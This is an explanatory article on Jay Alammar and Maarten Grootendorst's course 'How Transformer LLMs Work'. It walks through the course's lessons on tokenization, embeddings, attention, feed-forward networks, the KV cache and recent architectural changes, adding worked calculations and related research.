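# "How Transformer LLMs Work": the DeepLearning.AI course by Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst

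## The course and its opening lessons: from word counts to tokens

*How Transformer LLMs Work* (2025) is a free online course for beginners by Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst. It explains large language models (LLMs), neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and focuses on the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use. DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company founded by computer scientist Andrew Ng, released the course on 5 February 2025. It has 13 videos with animated diagrams, which run just under 95 minutes in total. Two of the videos come with notebooks, pages of code that learners can run and change.

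The course page for *How Transformer LLMs Work* lists Alammar as Director and Engineering Fellow at Cohere, which develops language models, and Grootendorst as Senior Clinical Data Scientist at the Netherlands Comprehensive Cancer Organization. Grootendorst has since moved to Google DeepMind, where he works in developer relations, according to a page about him from his publisher, O'Reilly.

Both men were already known for explaining machine learning in pictures. Alammar's blog post *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) first presents a translation model as a single black box, then explains it part by part. In 2024 the pair published a book with almost 300 drawings. Grootendorst's announcement of it, *Hands-On Large Language Models*, describes an "intuition-first approach". Alammar later added a note to *The Illustrated Transformer* saying that the course "brings the contents of this post up-to-date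 with animations".

In the first video, the *Introduction* by Ng, Alammar and Grootendorst (2025), Alammar says he hopes the course will teach learners to read papers that describe new models and follow the architectural details. Ng adds that people who have just learned how transformers work often react with "oh, that's it". He explains that the apparent magic comes from both the architecture and the "incredibly rich data" from which the models learn. The lessons deal almost entirely with the architecture.

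The list of lessons has grown since the launch. An early version of the course page listed 12 videos with a total running time of 85 minutes. It had no lesson on mixture of experts, a design that gives a model several alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A learner's undated completion page includes that lesson, along with an appendix that was in the early version but is not in the current list. The running times are consistent with the lesson being added later, since the current total is about 85 and a half minutes without its video, which lasts 9 minutes 27 seconds.

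Alammar may still have advertised mixture of experts on the first day. Blockchain News' *New Free Course on Transformer LLMs by Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst* (2025) attributes the phrase "mixture-of-expert models" and a course length of about 90 minutes to his launch post on X. This evidence is weak, since most of the article is about cryptocurrency prices, and DeepLearning.AI's own announcement, *New course! Enroll in How Transformer LLMs Work*, does not mention the subject. Alammar did call his announcement video *Learn how ChatGPT and DeepSeek models work*, and DeepSeek's best-known models use mixture of experts. He probably planned the lesson from the start and added the video after the other twelve, but the Blockchain News article is the only source for the wording of his post.

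### Word counts and word vectors

Grootendorst teaches lessons 2 to 6. He begins with a problem that predates neural networks. Computers calculate with numbers, so any program that works on text needs a way to turn words into numbers without losing too much of their meaning.

The simplest method in the course is bag-of-words. Grootendorst splits two short texts, "That is a cute dog" and "My cat is cute", at the spaces. This yields nine tokens, the units that a language program handles one at a time. Here each token is a whole word. "Is" and "cute" occur in both texts, so the vocabulary, the list of distinct tokens, has seven entries. The program represents a text as a list of counts, in vocabulary order, of how often each entry occurs in it.

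| | that | is | a | cute | dog | my | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a cute dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| My cat is cute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second text has become 0101011, a vector, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order. The order must be the same for every text so that the program can compare them. Here, the fourth number always stands for "cute". The entries are counts, so a text containing "cute" twice would have a 2 in that position. With a realistic vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, nearly every entry for a short sentence is zero.

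Word counts don't record word order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" produce the same vector. The counts also don't capture meaning, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" in the first text changes the vector as much as replacing it with "invoice". Grootendorst still recommends the method as a baseline, and word counts can work well for tasks such as sorting documents by topic.

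Word2vec, released in 2013, was one of the first successful attempts to represent the meaning of words in numbers. It gives each word an embedding, a vector whose values come from training instead of counting. In the third lesson, *Understanding Language Models: (Word) Embeddings*, Grootendorst starts each word with five random values. The program then predicts whether pairs of words are likely to be neighbours in a sentence, and after each prediction it adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After training on a body of text the size of Wikipedia, the values reflect which words tend to occur near each other.

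The video leaves out the formula, which is short. In the commonest version of word2vec, the predicted probability that two words are neighbours is

1 / (1 + e^(−u·v))

where u and v are the vectors of the two words and u·v is their dot product: multiply the vectors position by position and add up the results. A large positive dot product gives a probability near 1, a large negative one a probability near 0. For a pair that really stood together in the text, training pushes the dot product up. For a pair of words drawn at random, it pushes the dot product down. The random pairs are necessary, because a program that saw only true neighbours could answer "yes" every time and learn nothing. (Each word in fact has two vectors, one for its role as the centre of a pair and one for its role as the neighbour; users normally keep the first.)

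Words with similar meanings end up close together as a side effect of training. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "feed", "vet" and "fur", so the same corrections move their vectors in the same direction, even if the two words seldom appear together.

Grootendorst illustrates the resulting vector by labeling its positions as if they were properties. "Cats" scores high on "animal" and "plural" and low on "newborn", "human" and "fruit", while "puppy" scores high on "animal" and "newborn". He warns that this is only an illustration. Real embeddings can have more than a thousand positions, and nobody knows in advance what any one of them represents. Users can rely on distance, because similar words lie near each other, though which words count as similar depends on the training text. In the second lesson Grootendorst says the values in such vectors lie between 0 and 1, and in the third he says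 they lie between −1 and 1, which may confuse an attentive learner. In general, the values have no fixed limits.

The third lesson also has a first example of a token smaller than a word. "Vocalization" becomes "vocal" and "ization", each with its own embedding, and the average of the two can serve as an embedding for the whole word. Averaging can also produce an embedding for a sentence or a document. Word2vec uses whole words, but later models split them.

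### Attention, and the two families of transformer

Word2vec stores a single vector for each word, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about a loan as in one about a river. The vector has to be a compromise between the two meanings, and more training cannot fix this weakness. It matters a great deal for translation, since the two kinds of bank are usually different words in the other language.

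In the fourth lesson, *Understanding Language Models: Encoding and Decoding Context with Attention*, Grootendorst covers the recurrent neural network (RNN), the standard tool for the task in the mid-2010s. An RNN processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. After each word, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the word's vector. Translation systems of that period used two RNNs. The encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, the context embedding, and the decoder generated the translation from that vector.

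The example translates the English "I love llamas" into the Dutch "Ik hou van lama's". The decoder first produces "Ik". The system adds that word to the input and produces "hou" from "I love llamas Ik", and so on to the end of the sentence. A model that feeds its own output back in like this is called autoregressive, and today's chatbots still write this way, one token at a time.

The trouble lay in the context embedding. It had the same number of values whether the sentence had three words or sixty, and a long sentence did not fit. Attention, introduced in 2014, removed the bottleneck by giving the decoder access to the hidden states of all the source words. Before each output word the decoder computes a weight for every source word, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

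c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the hidden states for "I", "love" and "llamas" and the α's are the weights. When the next word due is "lama's", the weight on "llamas" might be 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, so that c is nearly the hidden state for "llamas". For "Ik" the weight would sit mostly on "I". The weights are fresh for every output word, which also lets the system cope with languages that put words in a different order. *Attention in Transformers*, another DeepLearning.AI course, has an example in which the second word of a French translation draws mainly on the fourth English word, "area".

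Grootendorst describes the encoder here as processing the sentence "in one go", which is misleading because an RNN has to finish one word before it can start the next. He returns to this sequential processing at the end of the lesson because it was the next obstacle. The steps could not run in parallel, so training on huge amounts of text was slow.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, removed the obstacle by keeping the encoder and decoder but dropping the recurrence. Attention became the only way for information to pass between words. The fifth lesson, *Understanding Language Models: Transformers*, follows the sentence "I love llamas" through this design. Each token starts with an embedding. Grootendorst says that these begin as random values, which is true only before training; in a finished model they have been learned, as word2vec's are.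 The encoder then applies self-attention, which adds information from the other tokens in the sentence to each token's vector. A later lesson explains the calculation. Next, a small neural network, called a feed-forward network, transforms each vector separately. The encoder repeats these two steps in a stack of blocks. The output is still one vector per token, but "bank" now has a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

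A decoder block has one more step than an encoder block. It first applies masked self-attention to the words of the translation so far, then attention to the encoder's output, then a feed-forward network. The mask blocks attention to later positions in the sentence. During training, the complete Dutch sentence is already available, so without a mask the model could learn to predict "hou" by attending to "hou" itself. Masking lets the decoder, like the encoder, train on every position in parallel without using the answers to make its predictions.

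Two families of models soon developed from the translation model. BERT, released in 2018, consists only of encoder blocks. It is trained to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Grootendorst describes the usual procedure as pre-training on large amounts of text with this task, then fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular job such as classification. The vector for an extra token at the start of the input summarizes the whole text, and a classifier can use it as input. Models of this type turn text into vectors for other programs to use. In the introduction, Ng mentions their use in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches documents for passages and passes them to a chatbot.

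GPT, short for Generative Pre-trained Transformer, consists only of decoder blocks. Because there is no encoder, each block has just masked self-attention and a feed-forward network, and the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. "Masked" here refers to the later positions that a token may not draw on, whereas in BERT's training it refers to words missing from the input, a difference that can confuse beginners. Grootendorst presents BERT first, but GPT is older by some months. Hugging Face's *How do Transformers work?* dates GPT to June 2018 and calls it the first pretrained transformer. The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors descend from the decoder-only design, and the course covers only that design from the seventh lesson on.

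Grootendorst ends the history with two measures of a model's size, context length and number of parameters. Context length is the number of tokens a model can process at once. His example is a maximum of 512, typical of the first GPT and of BERT, which has to hold both the user's question and the answer generated so far. Recent models accept far more. Parameters are the adjustable values in the network. GPT-1 had more than 100 million, GPT-2 over 1 billion and GPT-3 175 billion, and he notes that the models' abilities increased with the number of parameters.

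### The tokenizer notebook

So far "token" has mostly meant a word. The sixth lesson, the first with code, covers the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a fixed ID number. Grootendorst compares four token sizes, using a line that contains the word "bards" and a special symbol.

No list of words is complete, so a tokenizer that uses whole words has no number for a name or misspelling missing from its list. Most LLMs use subword tokens, which can be pieces of words, so a tokenizer without an entry for "bards" can write it as "b" and "ards". Single characters need only a small vocabulary, but they turn "bards" into five tokens, so the same text takes up more of the context length. Bytes, the units in which computers store characters, are smaller still. A plain English letter takes one byte, and a symbol such as an emoji takes several. Since there are only 256 possible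 bytes, a byte tokenizer can represent any text with a tiny vocabulary.

The lesson doesn't explain how a tokenizer gets its list of pieces. A widespread method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the combined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. In a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", "l" and "o" might combine first and then "lo" and "w", which makes "low" a single token. This process leaves common words whole and rare ones split into several pieces. GPT-4's tokenizer works this way, and BERT's uses a closely related method that scores possible combinations slightly differently.

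The notebook begins by running a "Hello World" greeting through BERT's tokenizer, which produces five ID numbers that the program then decodes. Three stand for "hello", "world" and the exclamation mark. The other two are markers that the tokenizer adds, a summary token at the start and a separator at the end. Grootendorst then writes a small function that prints each token on a coloured background, and tries it on a deliberately difficult text with words in capitals, numbers, tabs and unusual symbols. Alammar had similarly compared GPT-4, BERT and other tokenizers in an earlier YouTube video.

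| | BERT (cased version) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | almost 30,000 tokens | about 100,000 tokens |
| "Capitalization" | many pieces | two pieces |
| Added markers | at the start and the end | none |

BERT's tokenizer breaks "capitalization" into many short pieces, with hash signs in front of each piece that continues the one before. When it has no suitable piece for a symbol, it substitutes an "unknown" token, and the model can't recover the original. GPT-4's tokenizer needs only two tokens for the same word. It also handles tabs well, which helps with code, where indentation carries meaning. It can always fall back on bytes, so it doesn't need an "unknown" token for unusual symbols.

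Grootendorst calls GPT-4's tokenizer "Tiktoken", but tiktoken is OpenAI's software library, which can run several tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer is called cl100k_base, and a learner repeating the experiment with the library has to specify either that name or the model's name.

A larger vocabulary makes texts shorter in tokens, so more text fits into the context length and a model needs fewer steps to write an answer. But Grootendorst points out that the model has to learn a separate embedding for every token. The base version of BERT uses vectors of 768 values, so 30,000 tokens take up about 23 million parameters, roughly a fifth of the whole model. With 100,000 tokens, the embeddings would take up 77 million parameters, and with a million, the extreme case he mentions, 768 million, or about seven times base BERT's actual size. Many of those million tokens would also be so rare in the training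 text that their vectors would hardly change from their random starting values.

The tokenizer outputs ID numbers, and the model uses each one to look up a row in its embedding table. At this stage the vectors are still static, like word2vec's, so "bank" gets the same vector in every sentence.

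## How the course explains the prediction of the next token

Alammar takes over from Grootendorst in the seventh lesson, *Architectural Overview*. He divides the prediction of each new token into three stages. The first, covered in earlier lessons, turns the prompt into a series of embeddings. These vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, which do nearly all the computation. Finally, a layer called the language modeling head turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

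In his example the token "dear" has a probability of 40%, the highest of all. The lesson doesn't explain where such percentages come from. The head holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the output of the stack is the token's score. A function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

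If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would get 67%, 24% and 9%.

The program still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which Alammar says happens at a temperature of zero. Temperature is a setting that divides all the scores before the softmax. A low temperature widens the top token's lead and a high one narrows it. In the small example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top token's probability from 67% to 51%. Another method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and draws one of them at random. Because of such random choices, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same prompt.

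The program then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the whole process, the same loop as in the translation of "I love llamas". (Stored results from earlier passes, the KV cache, save most of the repeated work.)

Alammar describes each pass as a set of parallel tracks through the stack, one per token, so all the tokens of a prompt move through a block at the same time. He equates the maximum number of tracks with the context size. A model with a context of 16,000 tokens has up to 16,000 tracks, and a five-token prompt uses five of them. Only the last track's output determines the next token, but the other tracks are still necessary because the last one uses information from them in every block.

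### The feed-forward network as a store

In the eighth lesson, Alammar follows the prompt "The Shawshank", treating it as two tokens on two tracks. For each track, a block takes in a vector and outputs one of the same length, so the next block can use the output as its input. Within the block, self-attention and the feed-forward network each add their results to the vector already on the track instead of replacing it.

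Alammar starts with the feed-forward network. He says that even without attention, a model could complete the prompt with "Redemption", because that word so often follows "Shawshank" in internet text. In this explanation, the network's connections store statistics about which word comes next. He calls the idea a "reasonable first approach" and adds that such networks also do more complicated things.

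The "Shawshank" example works because the last token alone is enough to predict the next one. Without attention, the tracks are separate, so a model could learn only which token tends to follow which. Such a model would fail on "The capital of France is", a prompt from a later lesson, because the last track would have only "is" to predict from.

Inside the network, a first layer expands the vector and a second shrinks it back. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the calculation as

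FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the vector on the track, K and V are learned matrices, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a detector for some pattern in the text. The better x matches it, the more of the corresponding row of V goes into the output. In their illustration, one detector responds to text about a period of time that ends in "a", and its partner in V favours "while" as the next word. (They call the rows keys and values, but these are different from the keys and values in attention.)

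To find out what the detectors respond to, researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 detectors in a 16-layer model. A graduate student read the 25 passages that triggered each one most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every detector. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

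The findings so far support Alammar's picture, but Geva and colleagues also found that a single entry rarely determines the prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single entry, so most predictions combine several entries. The exceptions were often very common words or very short inputs, and "Redemption" after "The Shawshank" might be one of them.

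A more recent paper, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026), tests the storage idea in small models trained on random strings of 100 ones and zeros. The strings contain no patterns, so a model can learn them only by memorizing them. When the researchers switched to a new set of strings, the models forgot the old ones. The researchers then put the old feed-forward weights back into one-layer models and kept the new attention weights. Accuracy on the old strings rose above chance, so the feed-forward part had held at least some of the memories. Models with attention switched off throughout training failed to learn the strings at all.

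"Shawshank" is also a rare name, and many tokenizers would probably split it into pieces. In that case, the feed-forward network could complete the title only after attention had brought the pieces together. Busigin and Pinter studied this process in Meta's Llama 2 in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) by splitting words that its tokenizer normally keeps whole. "Po" and "or" gave nearly the same internal vector as "poor", but "err" and "or" gave one that matched "error" badly. The researchers copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

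| | Attention output copied | Feed-forward output copied |
|---|---|---|
| Same last piece ("po-or", "err-or") | 53% of the gap closed | at most 28% |
| Same first piece ("fo-lder", "fo-od") | 1% | 53% |

The attention and same-first-piece figures come from the second block, and the 28% from the third, where the feed-forward network had the largest effect. Attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward network's output, the match improved smoothly. They take this as evidence against a lookup that either finds an entry or doesn't. Their result concerns how models assemble words, so it doesn't show whether recalling a film title works the same way.

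Some designers have since given models a real lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that transformers have no built-in operation for retrieving knowledge and waste several early blocks reconstructing familiar names and phrases. The paper's module, Engram, uses the last few tokens to find rows in a large table. It compares these rows with the current vector on the track and reduces their influence if they don't fit the context. A model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on a general knowledge test than one with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. The gain was larger on a set of reasoning tasks, at 5 points, which the researchers attribute to the early blocks being free for other work.

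This design is no longer only experimental. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with a similar mechanism. Such a model could store the link between "The Shawshank" and "Redemption" in a table, much as in the course's simple picture.

### Self-attention in numbers

Alammar explains self-attention with the prompt "The dog chased the llama because it". Here "it" could refer to the dog or the llama, so he asks learners to assume that earlier text indicates the llama. Self-attention then adds some of the llama's representation to the vector for "it". He splits the process into two steps, relevance scoring and combining information.

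The ninth lesson adds the machinery. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To score relevance, the model compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. It then uses the scores to mix the values. Alammar describes these operations in words and refers learners who want the details to the course *Attention in Transformers*. The full formula is

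Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Masking removes the scores for later tokens before the softmax.

Suppose that vectors have only two positions and that only three tokens matter. The query for "it" is (1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
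|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 | (10, 0) |
| llama | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.58 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | (5, 5) |

The weights come from the softmax, the same function as in the language modeling head. The values here are arbitrary, with the first position standing for "dog" and the second for "llama". The weighted sum is

0.28 × (10, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 10) + 0.14 × (5, 5) = (3.5, 6.5)

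The new information for "it" therefore contains some of both "llama" and "dog", but more of "llama". In a trained model, the keys and queries would have to produce this result because of the earlier text about the llama.

The lesson doesn't name the softmax and says only that the scores add up to 100. It also leaves out the division by √d. Without that division, the weights in the example would change only modestly, to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. But real queries are much longer, and dot products tend to grow with length because they add up more terms. If one score is 10 points ahead of another, the softmax gives it about 22,000 times as much weight. Attention would then fall almost entirely on one token, and small adjustments during training would hardly affect the result.

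In the ninth lesson's diagram, "the dog" has the highest relevance, although the answer in the previous lesson was the llama. Alammar doesn't comment on the change. The numbers are only illustrative, and either animal would work as an example, but someone watching the two videos in a row could conclude that the calculation had given the wrong result.

The calculation so far is for one attention head. A layer has several, each with its own three matrices, so each can weight the same tokens differently. Training determines what each head does. One head might connect "it" with "llama" while another draws on "chased". The layer joins the heads' results into one long vector, then mixes them by multiplying that vector by another learned matrix.

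### A look at a real model

In the tenth lesson, *Model Example*, learners load Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The matching book chapter, O'Reilly's *Looking Inside Large Language Models*, uses the Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct version. Alammar first asks the model for an email apologizing to Sarah for a "tragic gardening mishap". He limits the answer to 50 tokens, so the email breaks off partway. Generating it takes about two minutes because the notebook runs on a CPU.

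He then prints the model's structure, which has the same parts as his diagrams. *Transformer* (Xie, 2026), a blog post with very similar code, gives the complete printout for Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. The parameter counts below follow from the sizes listed in that printout.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Embedding table (32,064 tokens × 3,072 values) | 98 million |
| Self-attention in each of 32 blocks | 38 million |
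| Feed-forward network in each of 32 blocks | 75 million |
| Language modeling head | 98 million |

The model has about 3.8 billion parameters in total. Two thirds of each block's parameters are in the feed-forward network, the same share that Geva and colleagues give for a typical transformer.

Alammar says that the feed-forward network expands the vector from about 3,000 values to 16,000 and then shrinks it again. The printout shows an extra step between the two layers. The first layer produces 16,384 values in two sets of 8,192. The network uses one set to scale the other, value by value, and passes the resulting 8,192 values to the second layer.

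The notebook takes "The capital of France is" through the model one stage at a time. The tokenizer returns five ID numbers, beginning with 450, 7483 and 310. The stack of blocks turns them into an array of 1 × 5 × 3,072 (one text, five tracks and 3,072 values per track). The language modeling head then produces an array of 1 × 5 × 32,064, which gives each track a score for every token in the vocabulary. Xie points out that the first track's scores are for the token after "The", the second's for the token after "The capital", and so on. The program takes the last track and picks the token with the highest score, number 3681, which the tokenizer decodes as "Paris".

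Alammar finds it fascinating that the model only ever handles numbers, never letters. In the seventh lesson he promises that by the end learners will see there is "no magic" in the transformer blocks. He keeps that promise for the architecture, since anyone who has followed the notebook can list every operation between the prompt and "Paris". But the list doesn't explain how this particular model connects France with Paris, because it would be the same for a model with random weights, which would produce nonsense.

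### What a trained model has learned to do

That question belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of 30 million "features", many of which each correspond to one recognizable concept. They could then trace which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

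One of their prompts, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", resembles the one in the notebook but needs an extra step. The model answers "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. To check the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which could not happen if the model used only a stored statistic about which word follows "is".

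They also found signs of planning. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them altered the probabilities of the final word. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The output appears one token at a time, as the course says, but the computation for one token can prepare for another several words later.

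How the model handles questions about facts also depends on more than storage. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it couldn't find a record of him. Features associated with declining to answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin.

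These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Much of the work also depended on people grouping and naming features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates both tasks and traces the feed-forward network's own units.

Much of this work still does not explain how the model assigns attention. Lindsey and colleagues copied the attention weights from the original model and treated them as fixed, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same. Their graphs can show how the model uses information about the llama once that information has reached "it", but not why attention gave the llama more weight than the dog.

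## Faster attention and mixture of experts

Self-attention takes more computation and memory as a text grows, because each new token needs the keys and values of every earlier token in every block. In the seventh and ninth lessons, Alammar covers several ways to reduce both. The eleventh and twelfth lessons cover the transformer block and how designers have changed it since 2017.

### The KV cache and the Llama 3.1 table

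Each pass through the model repeats most of the previous pass's computation. In *Architectural Overview*, Alammar explains that a program can store the results and reuse them. This works because masking prevents a new token from changing the vectors of earlier ones. The program keeps the earlier keys and values in a KV cache and computes only the new token's track. It can discard the old queries, since each query is used only for its own token.

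With a cache, generation has two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, and "time to first token" measures how long that takes. Each later pass computes a single track but has to read the entire cache from memory.

The ninth lesson ends with an exercise in reading the architecture table from Meta's Llama 3.1 paper, the newest such paper when Alammar recorded the video. He rounds some of the numbers for the 8B model. The exact numbers are in the course notes that Yuval, a learner, published as *AI For Developers*.

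| Entry in the table | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | transformer blocks |
| Model dimension | 4,096 | length of the vector on each track |
| FFN dimension | 14,336 | units inside the feed-forward network |
| Attention heads | 32 | sets of queries |
| Key/value heads | 8 | sets of keys and values |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 | tokens the tokenizer can produce |

These figures are enough to work out the size of the cache. Each head works with 4,096 / 32 = 128 values, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes. One token therefore needs

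2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

Each token's keys and values take 128 KiB, the product of 2 (one key and one value), 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. If all 32 attention heads had their own keys and values instead of sharing them, each token would need 512 KiB. Llama 3.1 accepts about 131,000 tokens, so a full context takes 16 GiB, roughly as much memory as the model's parameters. Without sharing, it would take 64 GiB.

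Phi-3-mini, the model in the course's notebook, doesn't share keys and values. Its printout shows queries, keys and values of 3,072 numbers each, so its cache takes 384 KiB per token, three times as much as Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

### Why sharing keys and values makes a model faster

Alammar presents two ways for attention heads to share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer use one set. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads has its own set. Llama's 32 heads, for example, form eight groups of four. He compares sharing to compression and says it is faster mainly because there are fewer parameters.

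The parameter saving is modest. In Llama 3.1 8B, grouping removes about 25 million parameters from each block, or 800 million in total, which is a tenth of the model's actual size. The papers that introduced the two methods give a more important reason to use them, which is that they reduce the time spent loading keys and values from memory.

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, pointed out that a chip can be a hundred times faster at arithmetic than at fetching numbers from memory. He estimated how many numbers the chip has to fetch per arithmetic operation during generation, ignoring constant factors:

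- multi-head attention: n/d + 1/b
- multi-query attention: 1/d + n/(d·h) + 1/b

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, d the length of the vectors, h the number of heads and b the number of texts that the chip processes together. The term 1/b comes from loading the model's parameters, which happens once for the whole batch. The term n/d comes from loading the cache, and larger batches don't reduce it because each text has its own cache. For a text of 4,096 tokens and vectors of 4,096 values, n/d is 1, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Sharing keys and values among 32 heads reduces this term from 1 to 1/32.

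Shazeer's experiment also separates the effect of memory traffic from that of parameter count. He trained two English–German translation models and enlarged the feed-forward networks of the one with multi-query attention so that both had 211 million parameters. The multi-query decoder still took only 3.8 microseconds per token, compared with 46 for the other model. Training time was almost the same, because training processes all positions in parallel and each load of keys and values serves many queries. Translation quality was slightly lower, at 26.5 instead of 26.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

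In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues tested the compromise on T5-XXL, a large encoder-decoder model from Google. They averaged the existing key and value matrices within each group, then trained the converted model for another 5% of the original number of training steps.

| Attention in T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
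| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Eight groups gave almost all of multi-query attention's speedup with almost none of its loss in quality. Alammar says grouping matters especially for larger models, which need more parameters to represent their training data. Ainslie and colleagues explain that larger models tend to have more heads, so sharing a single set of keys and values is a more drastic cut, while the number of groups can grow with the model. They tested only encoder-decoder models but expected grouping to have a stronger advantage over multi-query attention in decoder-only ones.

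In grouped-query attention, every head keeps its own queries and still compares them with all the earlier tokens. The saving comes from storing fewer keys and values. The name is easy to misunderstand, and Hugging Face's *What changed in the Transformer architecture* wrongly describes the method as dividing up the queries, in some versions so that each group covers different keys.

### Sparse attention

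Another way to save is to let a token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Alammar's example restricts layers 2, 4 and 6 to the last 4, 16 or 32 tokens and leaves the layers between them unrestricted. He then shows two patterns from the 2019 paper *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*. For the tenth token in a text, with windows and blocks of four, the options are:

| Pattern | Positions available to token 10 |
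|---|---|
| Full | 1 to 10 |
| Window | 7 to 10 |
| Strided | 7 to 10, plus every fourth position further back (6 and 2) |
| Fixed | its own block (9 and 10), plus the last position of each earlier block (4 and 8) |

Alammar describes the fixed pattern only as restricting attention to the current block. Taken literally, this would prevent a token from attending to anything before its block. In the 2019 paper, a token can also attend to the last positions of earlier blocks, which can carry information from the rest of their blocks.

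A window also shrinks the cache, because the program can delete keys and values that no later token will need. If half of Llama's 32 layers had a window of 4,096 tokens, the cache at full context would take about 8.25 GiB instead of 16. Distant information could still reach a new token through the layers without a window.

For contexts of up to a million tokens, Alammar refers learners to a blog post on ring attention, which spreads one long text over several GPUs. The matching book chapter also covers FlashAttention, according to notes by a reader named Qianqian. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention but moves less data between a GPU's small, fast memory and its large, slow memory.

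### Rotary embeddings and the rearranged block

The dot product of a query and a key contains information about the two tokens' positions only if the vectors do. The 2017 transformer added a position vector to each embedding before the first block. According to Yuval's notes, the eleventh lesson, *Recent Improvements*, explains that newer models use rotary embeddings (RoPE) to encode position inside self-attention, just before the model computes the relevance scores.

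The method treats the values of each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position m:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and θ is 10 degrees. At positions 8 and 2, their angles are 80 and 20 degrees, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. It is also 0.5 at positions 108 and 102, because the score depends on the distance between the tokens, not their absolute positions. A Llama head has 64 pairs, each with its own θ. Fast rotations distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow ones distinguish distant tokens. The value vectors are not rotated.

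According to Yuval's notes, developers made the change because of how they pack training data. If a training window holds 16,000 tokens and most documents are shorter, filling the gaps with zeros wastes computation, so developers put several documents in one window. The first word of the second document then has a misleading position number. Rotary embeddings help because distances between tokens in a document are the same wherever it starts. But developers could also restart the old numbering at each document. Rotary embeddings also don't stop a token from drawing on the previous document. Preventing that takes an extra mask, which Meta used for Llama 3.

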